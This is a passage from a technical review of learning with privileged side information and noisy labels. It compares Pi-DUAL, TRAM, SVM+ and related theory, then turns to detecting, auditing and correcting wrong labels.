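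Even when it works as intended, a gate whose only input is the annotator ID discounts every label from a careless annotator, including the correct ones. This does little harm when f has many other examples. It would do more harm if a careless annotator had labelled all the blurry photographs, because the gate would then discount the correct labels f could have used to learn to handle blur.

Wang and colleagues support the design by proving that, for linear regression, Pi-DUAL's error on clean targets depends on how many examples the gate gets wrong. But the theorem takes the gate as given and does not show when training will produce a good one.

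### Comparison with TRAM and SOP combined

Wang and colleagues compared basic Pi-DUAL only with methods that train one model in a single stage. This excluded the combination of TRAM and SOP, which trains in two stages and had reached 70.9% on the same labels in the 2023 study by Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues. With early stopping, Pi-DUAL leads that combination by 0.4 points, far less than its results vary between runs. The larger lead over TRAM++ therefore overstates how much Pi-DUAL improved on earlier work.

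The two studies used the same type of network and the same codebase, and they reported identical results for TRAM, TRAM++ and AFM. However, SOP alone scored 59.2% in the 2023 study and 51.3% in the 2024 study. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues trained SOP for 120 epochs, which may explain part of the difference, and the combination might also have scored lower under the 2024 settings. Pi-DUAL scored 73.8% at the last epoch, 2.9 points above the combination. It can also handle datasets too large for SOP.

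### Later work

Researchers have since proposed related methods, but no independent group appears to have repeated the CIFAR-10H experiment with Pi-DUAL, so the evidence for Pi-DUAL's lead comes from the original study.

*Knockout* (2024) uses annotator IDs and times in a simpler way, with a single network. During training, it replaces the side information of randomly selected examples with a placeholder, which the network always receives at test time. The paper reports results competitive with SOP and other methods when the side information is of high quality. However, when given the placeholder, the network learns to predict the observed labels from the photograph, so its target still includes the mistakes, as with TRAM.

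*Privileged information assisted learning from noisy correspondence* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) applies privileged information to a different kind of error. The data are pairs from two media, such as an image and a caption, and some pairs are mismatched.

*Weed Out, Then Harvest* (2025) adds two small sets of trainable weights to a language model, one for correct labels and one for wrong ones, and compares them to judge whether a text's label is correct. It doesn't use annotator records. To train this comparison, the method has GPT-4o label every text and treats the existing labels that match GPT-4o's as correct. This gives it an outside reference for which labels are correct, which Pi-DUAL's loss lacks. A project with a few hundred expert-checked labels could give Pi-DUAL a similar reference by training the gate on those examples, though nobody appears to have tested this.

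## When side information lowers a learner's risk

Most of the evidence for TRAM and Pi-DUAL comes from a few image datasets. To predict what side information will do on other data, researchers have tried to prove when it lowers a learner's risk (its expected loss on new examples). The proofs cover simple models, and each depends on an assumption that may not hold in a labelling project.

### SVM+ and the slack oracle

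The oldest results concern the support vector machine (SVM), which separates two classes, coded +1 and −1, by a boundary with a margin on each side. The slack ξᵢ measures how badly training example i violates the margin. It is 0 for an example that lies beyond the margin on the correct side, between 0 and 1 for one inside the margin but still on the correct side, and above 1 for a misclassified one. The SVM minimises

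½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ ξᵢ, subject to ỹᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0,

where w and b define the boundary and C sets the price of violations.

An ordinary SVM fits a separate slack for every example. SVM+, which Vapnik and Vashist introduced in 2009, instead predicts the slack from the side information, as ξᵢ = w′·aᵢ + b′, and adds a penalty on large w′. If a is the annotator's ID, all labels from one annotator share a slack. A careless annotator's labels can then have a large slack, which leaves the careful annotators' labels to determine the boundary. Classifying a new example requires only the boundary's parameters, w and b. *Machine learning with minimal use of quantum computers* (2026) still uses SVM+ to test side information from a quantum computer.

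*Learning to Transfer Privileged Information* (2014) illustrates the idea behind SVM+ with an imaginary "slack oracle" that tells the learner the slacks of the best possible boundary. The right-hand side of each constraint is then a known number, and at least one boundary satisfies all the constraints. As a result, the learner's excess error relative to the best boundary is of order 1/n rather than 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples.

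A learner can rule out bad boundaries with fewer examples if some boundary makes no mistakes, because it can then discard any boundary that makes one. A boundary with a 1% error rate has only a 0.7% chance of getting through 500 examples without a mistake, and the error rates of the remaining boundaries shrink in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of examples. If every boundary makes mistakes, the learner has to compare estimated error rates, whose standard errors shrink only as 1/√n. Cutting the excess error to a tenth takes about 10 times as many examples at the 1/n rate and 100 times as many at the 1/√n rate.

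These slacks are normally unknown, because they depend on the best boundary, which the learner is trying to find. A slack above 1 means that the best boundary disagrees with the label, so a full list of slacks would already identify most of the wrong labels. SVM+ therefore has to estimate the slacks from the side information a. Provodin and colleagues point out that the fast rate then also requires that the functions predicting slack from a be simpler than those predicting the label from x, and that what the learner takes from a itself lead to convergence faster than 1/√n. The second requirement comes close to assuming the result. The proofs also apply only to SVMs and their kernel versions, not to deep networks.

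### Why lower entropy is not enough

Collier and colleagues motivate TRAM with a short lemma about entropy, which measures how uncertain a label is:

if I(ỹ; a | x) > 0, then H(ỹ | x, a) < H(ỹ | x).

Here H is the entropy of the observed label given the quantities after the bar, and I is the information that a adds about the label once x is known. The lemma follows from the definition of I as the difference between the two entropies.

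In the dataset where one annotator labels 10% of the photographs by picking at random among ten classes, the entropy of the observed label is 0.33 bits given the photograph and the annotator's ID, and 0.72 bits given only the photograph. No model without the ID can have an average log loss below 0.72 bits on observed labels, however it was trained. The lemma describes the advantage of a model that still has a after training, but the deployed model doesn't have access to a.

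Using the observed label itself as side information reduces the entropy to zero, the largest reduction possible, but TRAM then did far worse than an ordinary network.

When nothing else changes, information about the label can still track the benefit. Collier and colleagues repeated their sine experiment with increasing noise that a did not explain. As the standard deviation of that noise rose from 0.1 to 2.0, the advantage of training with a shrank, and their estimate of I fell from 0.408 to 0.024. But any advantage must come from learning a better function of x from limited data, which the lemma does not cover.

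### A linear model in which side information helps

Collier and colleagues do deal with it for linear regression. They assume that

ỹ = x·w + a·v + ε,

where ε is random noise with variance σ². Essay marks are a possible example: x describes the essay, and a·v is how far a particular examiner tends to mark above or below the others. The side information can depend on x, with mean μ(x).

They compare two learners. One fits ỹ from x alone by least squares. The other fits ỹ from x and a together, and at test time replaces the missing a with μ(x), which Collier and colleagues assume it knows exactly. The learner with side information has the lower risk if at least one of these quantities is large enough:

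- the variance in ỹ that comes from a, once x is known;
- the part of μ(x)·v that no linear function of x can reproduce, or in their terms the part outside the span of x.

A learner without the side information a has to treat the differences between examiners as noise, so its risk rises with the variance of those differences. Suppose there are 200 marks and 10 input features, the noise variance σ² is 1, and a single side feature, unrelated to x and with mean zero, adds a further variance of 1. The excess risk (the part due to errors in the fitted coefficients) is (1 + 1) × 10/200 = 0.10 without the side feature and about 0.050 with it.

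Using side information can also raise the risk, because the learner must estimate v as well. If the same variance of 1 came from 100 unrelated side features, the excess risk with side information would be about 0.106, slightly higher than if the learner ignored them. Annotator IDs normally enter a regression as one feature per annotator, so a project with many annotators and few labels from each could easily do worse by using the IDs than by ignoring them.

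The condition about the span of x is a less convincing argument for side information. If examiners are harsher on both very short and very long essays, μ(x) is a curve that a straight line in essay length cannot fit. Collier and colleagues give the learner with side information that curve at test time, but an ordinary regression could use the same curve as an extra input without data on who marked which essay.

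This matters for methods that average over a. In another version of the analysis, Collier and colleagues average both learners' predictions over fresh draws of the side information, including the draws behind the training targets. The variance condition then disappears, leaving only the condition about the span. If μ(x) is a linear function of x, side information can never lower the risk under their inequality. A real project could not do this averaging for the ordinary learner, however, because it would need new annotators to relabel the same examples.

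In this model, too, the risk is the error in predicting ỹ, which includes the examiners' habits. The model adds a shift to each target, so it doesn't describe an annotator who ignores the input and picks at random. Provodin and colleagues add that nobody can work out the same conditions for more complicated models, so a team using a deep network has no such conditions to check.

### Why distillation loses the gain

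Provodin and colleagues examine distillation in the same linear model, with x and a independent and a student that fits only the teacher's predictions. An earlier analysis had found that this lowers the variance of the student's coefficients when the teacher also labels extra, unlabelled examples. Provodin and colleagues repeat the calculation without unlabelled examples. With d input features and m side features, they obtain these expected squared errors for the coefficients:

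- ordinary regression: d(σ² + ‖v‖²) / (n − d − 1);
- distillation: d‖v‖² / (n − d − 1) + dσ² / (n − d − m − 1).

The error for distillation is slightly higher. With 200 examples, 10 features of each kind, and σ² and ‖v‖² both equal to 1, it rises from 0.106 to 0.109.

However, the calculation treats a term as negligible when it is about as large as the rise. With the term included, distillation and ordinary regression give exactly the same coefficients. A least-squares teacher's predictions differ from the observed targets only by residuals that are uncorrelated with all of its inputs, including x. The student's regression depends only on correlations with x, so fitting it to the teacher's predictions gives the same result as fitting it to the original targets. Distillation therefore does no harm here, though Provodin and colleagues are right that it brings no benefit.

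Side information helps in this model if the learner keeps the coefficients of x from the joint fit, as in the example where the excess risk fell from 0.10 to 0.050. The student loses that gain when it refits those coefficients from scratch. TRAM's head without side information also refits the observed labels, using frozen features. If the features were linear and preserved everything in x, this head would reproduce ordinary regression too. TRAM's gains must therefore come from what a nonlinear extractor learns or leaves out.

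Unlabelled examples would help the student because the effect of the side information a averages out over more inputs. This works when a can exist without a label, as clicks and medical measurements can, but an unlabelled photograph has no annotator ID or response time.

### How the gain changes with the amount of data

In the linear example with 20,000 marks instead of 200, the excess risk is about 0.0010 without side information and 0.0005 with it. Side information still halves the excess, but the difference would be too small to matter in most projects.

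Side information can harm a learner that has very little data. *On Efficiency of Learning Under Privileged Information* (Nouretdinov, 2022) shows this with a model small enough to compute exactly. Every example has the same input, and its label is "odd" with probability 0.6 and "even" otherwise. The side information is a number from 1 to 4 that is odd or even to match the label. The number 1 has probability 0.4, and the others have probability 0.2 each. One learner predicts the more common label in its training set. The other finds the most common number and predicts the label that matches it.

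After three examples, the learner that uses the numbers is 1.6 percentage points less likely to choose "odd", the better answer. After 20 examples, it is 2.2 points more likely to choose it, and its advantage peaks at about 40 examples before shrinking. When Nouretdinov changes the probabilities of 1 and 3 to 0.5 and 0.1, the advantage after 20 examples grows to about 10 points.

This pattern depends on the most common number being odd. If the probabilities of 1, 2, 3 and 4 were 0.30, 0.35, 0.30 and 0.05, "odd" would still be right 60% of the time, but 2 would be the most common number. With enough data, the learner that uses the numbers would almost always choose "even". Side information that describes real subgroups can therefore do harm that more data doesn't fix if the method uses it badly.

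### Pi-DUAL's risk comparison

Wang and colleagues' theorem for Pi-DUAL is closer to the problem of wrong labels because risk is measured on clean targets. The setting is again linear regression. A correct example has the target x·w + ε and a wrong one has the target a·v + ε, so x has no effect on a wrong target.

A mask decides which examples train the prediction model. Let mᵢ be 1 if the prediction model keeps example i and 0 if it rejects it. This is the reverse of Pi-DUAL's gate, which is near 1 for labels judged wrong. The learner chooses ŵ and v̂ to minimise

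Σᵢ (ỹᵢ − mᵢ xᵢ·ŵ − (1 − mᵢ) aᵢ·v̂)².

Wang and colleagues compare Pi-DUAL with plain least squares fitted to all the examples. They conclude that the bias of least squares grows with the number of wrong labels, while the bias of Pi-DUAL depends only on the number of examples where the mask is wrong. However, Pi-DUAL has a higher variance.

No example is both kept and rejected, so the sum splits into one part for the kept examples, which contains only ŵ, and one for the rejected examples, which contains only v̂. The estimate ŵ is therefore exactly what least squares gives on the kept examples. Once the mask is fixed, a has no further influence on the prediction model, so the theorem is about filtering. Keeping a wrong label causes bias, while rejecting a correct one only increases the variance.

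Take 100 examples with the same input, so that the model has a single number to estimate. The true value is 1. Of the targets, 80 are correct and centred at 1, and 20 are wrong and centred at −1, all with a noise variance of 1. If the model keeps k targets, b of them wrong, and the centres differ by Δ, then

excess risk = (bΔ/k)² + 1/k.

| Examples kept | Correct | Wrong | Squared bias | Variance | Excess risk |
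|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (plain least squares) | 80 | 20 | 0.160 | 0.010 | 0.170 |
| Perfect mask | 80 | 0 | 0 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 |
| 8 correct labels rejected | 72 | 0 | 0 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| 4 wrong labels kept | 80 | 4 | 0.009 | 0.012 | 0.021 |
| Both mistakes | 72 | 4 | 0.011 | 0.013 | 0.024 |

Even the mask with 12 mistakes removes most of the excess risk. Keeping 4 wrong labels does more harm than rejecting 8 correct ones, and the model would have to reject 32 correct labels to do as much harm. This favours a strict filter when the wrong targets lie far from the correct ones.

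Filtering can raise the risk when the centres are close together. With a perfect mask, it lowers the risk only if (0.2Δ)² + 1/100 is greater than 1/80, that is, if the centres differ by more than 0.25. Below that, the 20 wrong targets are so nearly right that keeping them gives a lower risk. With 10,000 examples in the same proportions, the threshold falls to 0.025, because variance shrinks with more data and bias does not.

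### What it takes to learn the mask

The theorem assumes the mask is given, but a real learner has to find it. In the example, a learner could swap the two groups, fitting the 20 wrong targets with the prediction model and the 80 correct ones with the noise model. If a is also constant, the swap would not change the training loss.

The formula can also be inaccurate when the learner derives the mask from the targets. Suppose the model keeps every target above 0, the midpoint between the two centres. On average, it keeps about 67 correct targets and 3 wrong ones. For a fixed mask with these counts, the formula gives an excess risk of 0.022. The actual excess risk is about 0.073, because the rule also rejects correct targets with strongly negative noise, which makes the average of the rest too high.

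Pi-DUAL's gate runs a similar risk, because random identifiers let it respond to individual labels. A gate given only the IDs of a few annotators who each provided many labels is much less able to do this.

The same trade-off appears in a theory of learners that use a to choose which examples to ignore. In *On the Capacity Limits of Privileged ERM*, Sharoni and Sabato (2023) measure the flexibility of a set of yes-or-no rules by its VC dimension, the largest number of examples for which the rules can produce every possible pattern of answers. If a rule can decide separately for each annotator whether to ignore their labels, the VC dimension is the number of annotators. If every label has a unique identifier and the rules are unrestricted, the VC dimension is the number of labels, and the learner can ignore any set of examples.

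In an earlier theory, the VC dimension of the combined problem was the sum of the dimensions for x and for a. Sharoni and Sabato disprove this with two sets of rules that each have dimension 1 but have dimension 3 when combined, and they prove an upper bound of about 13.8 times the sum plus one. They conclude that using a can improve the worst-case guarantee only if the rules for a are about as simple as those for x, or simpler.

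This is more a reason to be cautious about very detailed records than a reason to doubt Pi-DUAL. In the version that Sharoni and Sabato analyse, ignoring an example adds as much to the training loss as misclassifying it, so the learner never reduces that loss by dropping a suspicious label. But Pi-DUAL's loss falls when its gate and noise network account for a wrong label.

### A general bound from 2026

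Bokov and colleagues (September 2026) tried to avoid a separate proof for each method by using PAC-Bayesian theory, which bounds the risk of a learner that holds a probability distribution over predictors instead of choosing one. The learner starts from a prior, fixed before it sees any data. Training then multiplies each predictor's weight by e^(−λr), where r is the predictor's average training loss and λ sets how strongly the data affect the weights. Z, the average of e^(−λr) over the prior, is large if many of the prior's predictors fit the training labels well, and a large Z gives a low upper bound on risk.

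They compute Z for predictors that never have a, and Z* for predictors that always have it, even at test time. The upper bound is lower with side information exactly when

log Z* − log Z > 0.

A team could estimate this gap from the training data before committing to a model. But a lower upper bound does not prove a lower risk, since the true risk can lie anywhere below the bound. To show that the risks differ, Bokov and colleagues also need a lower bound for the learner without side information, which makes the test demanding. Suppose there are 10,000 examples, λ is 4,000, and each learner's distribution has a KL divergence of 100 from its prior. If the training error is 10% with side information, it must exceed about 20% without it for the bounds to separate at 90% confidence.

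A further condition covers the loss of a at test time. It uses a fixed rule, the deployment map, that turns each predictor with a into one without it, for example by discarding TRAM's head with side information. The upper bound for the deployed learner is lower than for one that never had a if

log Z* − log Z > λD,

where D is the rise in average training loss when the map removes a. This handles the observed label sensibly. A predictor that copies it has no training loss, so the gap can be large, but D is large as well because nothing useful remains after deployment. The map must not depend on the training sample, however, which excludes AFM's practice of averaging over side information drawn from the training set.

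The guarantees assume that the loss always lies between 0 and 1. Classification error meets this condition, but log loss does not, because a confident mistake can make it arbitrarily large. Bokov and colleagues used log loss in both of their tests, and they accept that the guarantees do not strictly apply there.

In one test, the learner estimated the density of two overlapping clusters from 8 points, with each point's cluster as side information. Across different amounts of overlap, the gap correlated with the gain in test likelihood (0.91). The gap can never be positive in this test, because the likelihood of a point is a sum over both clusters without side information and only one term of that sum with it, so Z* cannot exceed Z. The test therefore supports using the gap to rank situations, but not using zero as the point where side information starts to help.

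The bounds also assume that test examples come from the same distribution as the training examples. When some training labels are wrong, the bounds therefore apply to the risk of predicting the observed labels, including the wrong ones.

### An argument for foundation models

Ding and Akoglu (2026), in *Toward Privileged Foundation Models*, make a stronger claim about networks trained on many synthetic tables of data. Given a new table with some labelled rows, such a network predicts the labels of other rows without further training. The developers know the program that generated each synthetic table, and Ding and Akoglu use a description of that program as side information. According to their theorem, this information lowers the best achievable risk whenever the table leaves some doubt about the program.

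The proof depends on the assumption that the predictor still has the description, or an equally good substitute, at test time. In the formal statement, predictors with side information take the description as an input. The deployed network has to reconstruct the description from the table, and a reconstruction can't contain information about the program that the table lacks.

Suppose a coin comes up heads either 90% or 10% of the time, with equal chances, and we see one flip. The best prediction for the next flip is the same result, which is wrong 18% of the time. Someone who knew the coin's bias would be wrong 10% of the time. Training on thousands of coins with known biases can teach a network this rule faster, but the network will still be wrong at least 18% of the time when it sees only one flip of a new coin.

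Ding and Akoglu also state a theorem about summary statistics of the table, which remain available at test time, but its proof contradicts its assumptions. They assume that a predictor with side information has a risk no higher than that of the best ordinary predictor, and that some ordinary predictor does at least as well as the one with side information on every input. Together, these assumptions make the risk with side information equal to the best ordinary predictor's risk. A later step in the proof is therefore impossible, because it requires every ordinary predictor to be worse than the one with side information by a fixed amount.

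For finite data, they assume that the error of a teacher with side information falls faster than 1/√n, and that the student's error in matching the teacher does too. They then add the two errors, which gives a faster overall rate if the teacher's set of functions is also simple enough. This is much the same assumption as in the theory of SVM+, and they do not derive it for their network.

The experiments show faster training. The network trained with program descriptions took 900 epochs to reach the training loss that the ordinary network reached after 1,500. On 57 real datasets, its results after 650 or 700 epochs did not differ significantly from the ordinary network's after 920 to 1,050, although this does not prove that they were equal. Reaching the same loss sooner can save a lot of computation, but it is not evidence of a lower achievable risk.

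## Scoring examples and deciding which labels to distrust

A trained Pi-DUAL gives two scores for every label in its training set. The confidence score is the probability that the prediction network gives to the observed label, and the gate score is the gate's output. A low confidence score or a high gate score suggests that the label is wrong. In the earlier example of a ship labelled "dog", the confidence score was 0.018 and the gate score was 0.9, so both suggested a mistake.

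The confidence score depends on the photograph and the observed label. The annotator's records affect it only through training. The gate's only inputs are the records and the random identifier, so it can give a high score to a label that matches the photograph.

| Confidence in the label | Gate | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Low | High | A careless mistake |
| Low | Low | A difficult or rare photograph, or a careful annotator's mistake |
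| High | High | A correct label from an unreliable annotator |
| High | Low | A correct label, or a mistake that most annotators make |

Wang and colleagues tested the two scores separately and don't report combining them. They recommend using the confidence score by default and the gate when the side information is good.

### How well the scores rank wrong labels

The table gives the AUC of each score with early stopping. Every column except the last uses the network's confidence in the observed label. ELR and SOP have no results on ImageNet-PI because they would need too many extra parameters.

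| Benchmark | Ordinary network | ELR | SOP | TRAM++ | Pi-DUAL, confidence | Pi-DUAL, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 0.810 | 0.745 | 0.808 | 0.834 | 0.954 | 0.982 |
| CIFAR-10N | 0.951 | 0.968 | 0.964 | 0.955 | 0.962 | 0.808 |
| CIFAR-100N | 0.883 | 0.876 | 0.889 | 0.883 | 0.911 | 0.726 |
| ImageNet-PI, low-noise | 0.935 | – | – | 0.937 | 0.953 | 0.952 |
| ImageNet-PI, high-noise | 0.941 | – | – | 0.959 | 0.986 | 0.986 |

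On CIFAR-10H, the gate ranks a wrong label and a correct one in the wrong order 1.8% of the time, compared with 16.6% for TRAM++. The gate does much worse on CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, whose records are averages over groups of labels. The confidence score still performs well on both because it can still use the photograph.

The gate's result on CIFAR-10H is probably better than most projects could expect, because the annotator's ID alone identifies so many of the mistakes in the "worst" version. The gate also trained on the labels it scores, and nearly unique records let it respond to individual examples. The confidence score is probably safer for a new batch of labels.

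Early stopping affects the methods very differently. These are the AUCs on CIFAR-10H:

| Score | With early stopping | Last epoch |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.810 | 0.558 |
| ELR | 0.745 | 0.660 |
| SOP | 0.808 | 0.743 |
| TRAM++ | 0.834 | 0.887 |
| Pi-DUAL, confidence | 0.954 | 0.972 |
| Pi-DUAL, gate | 0.982 | 0.983 |

By the last epoch, the ordinary network has memorised most of the wrong labels, so it is about as confident in them as in the correct ones, and its score is little better than chance. In Pi-DUAL, the noise network fits the wrong labels, so the prediction network's confidence in them stays low while its confidence in the correct ones keeps rising. On ImageNet-PI, where the ordinary network never fits most of the wrong labels, its AUC is the same with and without early stopping.

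### Detectors that need no side information

A team without annotator records can still rank its labels by an ordinary network's loss, but this fails once the network has memorised the wrong labels. Two families of methods are designed to avoid that problem.

Methods based on training dynamics use the whole course of training. Area under the margin (AUM) takes the raw output for the observed label, subtracts the highest output for any other class, and averages the difference over all epochs. Suppose a correct label has a margin of 5 for all 90 epochs, while a wrong one has a margin of −4 for the first 30 epochs and 5 for the remaining 60, after the network memorises it. Both labels end with the same margin, but their averages are 5 and 2. Dataset cartography instead averages the probability of the observed label over the epochs.

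Confident learning keeps each label out of the training set of the network that judges it:

1. Split the data into, say, four parts. Predict the labels in each part with a network trained on the other three.
2. For each class, average the probability of that class over all examples labelled with it. This average is the class's threshold.
3. Count an example labelled "dog" as a probable ship if its probability for "ship" exceeds the threshold for ships. If it exceeds several thresholds, choose the most probable class.
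4. Scale the counts to the number of labels in each class. This gives an estimate of how many "dog" labels belong to ships, and the method flags that many of the most suspicious ones.

The thresholds are lower for classes that are harder for the networks to recognise. If the average is 0.8 for ships and 0.6 for cats, a probability of 0.65 is enough to count an example as a cat but not as a ship.

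*Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) compared these approaches on image and tabular data. Each method flagged a share of the labels equal to the noise rate. The table shows the percentage of wrong labels that each method missed on the four image sets with real noise.

| Method | CIFAR-10N "aggregate" (9% wrong) | CIFAR-10N "worst" (40%) | Clothing1M (38%) | Food-101N (19%) |
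|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss at the last epoch | 33.9 | 15.8 | 32.3 | 43.8 |
| Confident learning (flags by class) | 37.4 | 16.5 | 38.4 | 44.7 |
| Dataset cartography | 25.2 | 15.4 | 31.6 | 33.1 |
| AUM | 23.9 | 13.1 | 29.1 | 37.7 |
| Margin of the averaged probabilities | 23.4 | 12.6 | 28.4 | 35.1 |

The last method, proposed by Pickler and colleagues, averages the probabilities over the epochs before taking the margin. It was the most reliable method overall, though not the best in every case. Their "last epoch" is the one they chose for its validation accuracy, so the loss was still useful for scoring examples. Training several networks, as confident learning does, did not consistently help.

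*Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) deals with a model that has already memorised the wrong labels and comes without its training history. If p is the probability of the observed label, every part of the loss gradient contains the factor 1 − p. Memorisation drives this factor towards zero, so the loss and the size of the gradient become uninformative. Dividing the gradient by its total size cancels the factor and leaves only the gradient's pattern across the network's weights. The method compares this pattern with the average pattern for each class, gives the example the label of the closest other class, and flags the original label if the new one fits better.

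On CIFAR-10N "worst", after the network had fitted 99% of the wrong labels, this method had an AUC of 0.965, compared with 0.757 for the loss. It flagged 72% of the wrong labels, and 97% of the labels it flagged were wrong. Confident learning had an AUC of 0.967 but required four more training runs. The loss after two epochs did better than both, with an AUC of 0.980, so anyone who trains their own model can do at least as well by saving an early version and using its loss.

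Neither comparison includes a method with side information, and Wang and colleagues did not test AUM or confident learning. Nobody appears to have compared the two kinds of detector on the same labels. Li and colleagues use a "uniform" version of CIFAR-10H, with about 5% noise, so their results don't provide that comparison. Pi-DUAL's lead over an ordinary network on CIFAR-10H probably overstates its advantage, because averaging over epochs might have improved the ordinary network's score.

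### Why a high AUC does not settle the threshold

After ranking the examples, a team has to decide how many to flag. That depends on precision, the share of flagged labels that are wrong. Suppose that in a dataset of 50,000 examples, a threshold flags 90% of the wrong labels and 5% of the correct ones.

| Noise rate | Wrong labels flagged | Correct labels flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40.2% | 18,090 | 1,495 | 92% |
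| 5% | 2,250 | 2,375 | 49% |

The detector is equally good in both cases and could have the same AUC, but its precision falls because the second dataset has far more correct labels to flag by mistake. To reach 90% precision there while still catching 90% of the wrong labels, the detector could flag only about 0.5% of the correct ones. Results from a benchmark with 40% noise are therefore a poor guide to how many flags will be right in a carefully labelled dataset.

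The same problem arises between classes. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) reviewed all 400,000 labels in a collection of scanned documents and found that 1.5% of the "resume" labels and 31.3% of the "letter" labels were wrong. The detector above would have a precision of about 22% for resumes and 89% for letters.

Some methods choose their own threshold, but the results still need checking. Confident learning flagged 4.6% of the examples in CIFAR-100 with its original labels, which Li and colleagues treat as correct.

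### Setting the threshold with an audit

A project can estimate precision by checking a random sample from each part of the ranking:

1. Rank all the labels by suspicion and divide them into bands.
2. Draw a random sample from every band, including the least suspicious one.
3. Shuffle the samples together and have experts label them without seeing the score or the original label.
4. Estimate the share of wrong labels in each band.
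5. Review the remaining labels in a band if the errors found are worth more than the checking costs.

Here is a made-up audit of 50,000 labels:

| Band | Labels | Checked | Found wrong | Estimated wrong labels | Checks per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most suspicious | 1,000 | 100 | 85 | 850 | 1.2 |
| Second | 2,000 | 100 | 45 | 900 | 2.2 |
| Third | 5,000 | 100 | 8 | 400 | 12.5 |
| Least suspicious | 42,000 | 200 | 2 | 420 | 100 |

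If checking a label costs 50 cents and leaving an error in the data costs 5 dollars, reviewing a band saves money when more than 10% of its labels are wrong. The first two bands clearly exceed that rate. The third band's estimated error rate is 8%, with a standard error of 2.7 points, which is too close to 10% to decide, so the project should check more of its labels first.

Reviewing the first two bands would find about 1,750 of an estimated 2,570 wrong labels, or 68%. This share is much less certain than the precision. Two errors in 200 checks are consistent with about 50 to 1,500 wrong labels in the last band, so the true share could be between about 48% and 80%. A project that audits only its flagged labels can't estimate this share.

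The audited labels can also show whether the confidence score or the gate works better on the project's own data. Using them to fine-tune a detector is less worthwhile. Pickler and colleagues tried this with known answers for 1%, 5% and 10% of the training labels, and the ranking of the methods rarely changed. They suggest correcting flagged labels instead.

### Removing, relabelling and down-weighting

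Removing flagged examples is the simplest option, and it often works. When Li and colleagues did this in 22 settings with noisy labels and retrained, test accuracy rose in every one, by 11.5 points on average. With one type of network on CIFAR-10N "worst", accuracy rose from 72.1% to 89.1%, compared with 73.0% after they removed the same number of random examples. However, they had deliberately trained the original networks long enough to memorise the mistakes, so early stopping might have achieved part of the gain. With about 5% noise on CIFAR-10H, accuracy rose only from 96.6% to 97.0%.

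Removing a few correctly labelled examples did little harm. On clean training sets, the same procedure removed up to 1.2% of the examples and changed accuracy by at most 0.13 points. The harm could be greater in a small dataset or a rare class.

Relabelling keeps the example, but an automatic correction can be wrong too. Let P be the precision of the flags and q the share of wrong labels for which the proposed correction is right. Before relabelling, a share P of the flagged labels is wrong. Afterwards the share is P(1 − q) + (1 − P), because every flagged label that was correct becomes wrong. Relabelling therefore reduces the number of errors only if

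P > 1 / (1 + q).

In the experiments by Li and colleagues, the proposed class was right for between 39% and 93% of the wrong labels, with a median of 73%. At 73%, relabelling reduces errors only if precision exceeds 58%. With 1,000 flagged labels and a precision of 90%, relabelling would cut the errors among them from 900 to 343. At the 49% precision from the earlier example, it would raise them from 490 to about 640.

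*Classifying Long-tailed and Label-noise Data via Disentangling and Unlearning* (2025) reports that automatic correction works less well for rare classes and can add new mistakes. It makes sense to reserve human review for these classes and to keep the original labels on file, even if they are changed or discarded.

Down-weighting avoids a sharp threshold. Each example's loss is multiplied by the estimated chance that its label is correct, which in the audit above would be 0.15 for the first band, 0.55 for the second, 0.92 for the third and 0.99 for the last. Down-weighting suits the second band, where removal would discard more correct labels than wrong ones. But a small weight only slows memorisation, and a network that trains for long enough may still fit the wrong label. Pi-DUAL's gate already reduces the effect of suspicious labels during training, so someone who only wants a better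 model may not need a separate cleaning step.

Another possibility is to discard the label but keep the photograph as an unlabelled example, as DivideMix does.

In a test set, people should review flagged labels before anyone changes or removes them. A detector flags many of the examples that its model gets wrong, so removing the flagged examples can raise the model's measured accuracy even if every label was correct.

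### Hard and rare examples

Low confidence in a label may only mean that the network has not yet learned to recognise that kind of example. Li and colleagues tested their method on CIFAR-100 with its original labels. After two epochs, when the network still misclassified 8.8% of the examples, the method flagged 65% of those misclassified examples but only 3.6% of the others. After 40 epochs, it flagged 1.0% of all examples. Training for longer before flagging reduces these false alarms, but it also gives the network time to memorise wrong labels.

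Side information does not prevent such errors. In one ImageNet-PI photograph that Wang and colleagues show, the label "crane" is correct, but the gate gives it a score of 0.93 and the prediction network outputs "fire truck", a mistake many people might also have made.

Detectors also miss many mistakes on difficult photographs. In CIFAR-10H with 5% noise, 62% of the wrong labels were on images for which fewer than 90% of annotators chose the reference class. The method caught 11–18% of the wrong labels on these images and 39% on the others. An audit that samples only the most suspicious labels would therefore make the data look better than they are.

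A global threshold could remove every example of a rare class. If a dataset has 20 photographs of a rare bird and the network never learns to recognise it, all 20 will have low confidence. A low gate score is then a reason to send the photographs to an expert instead of deleting them.

### Careful annotators with bad records

Some projects judge labels entirely by who supplied them. *MathDebugger* (2025), a dataset of flawed mathematics problems, excluded every label from annotators whose accuracy fell below 90%. This rule would discard all the labels from an annotator who is 88% accurate, even though most of them are correct.

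The rule is even less fair when a project measures accuracy on a small sample. Someone who is right 92% of the time has about a one in five chance of scoring below 90% on 50 randomly chosen items. Sampling error was not a problem in *MathDebugger* because reviewers had checked every label. Few projects can do that.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* notes that even skilled and attentive annotators make mistakes on blurred images and ambiguous sentences. A project can therefore compare each annotator with others who labelled the same items, or at least items of similar difficulty. It can also require a second sign of trouble, such as low confidence in the label, before it removes anything. The annotator's ID then affects which labels get checked first, but isn't enough on its own to remove a label.

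### When people disagree about the right answer

A label may look wrong only because it reflects a less common reading. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) studied this with 500 pairs of sentences. Four annotators judged whether the first sentence in each pair implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. They could choose several answers and had to explain each one. At least a month later, they judged all the explanations, including their own, without being told who had written them.

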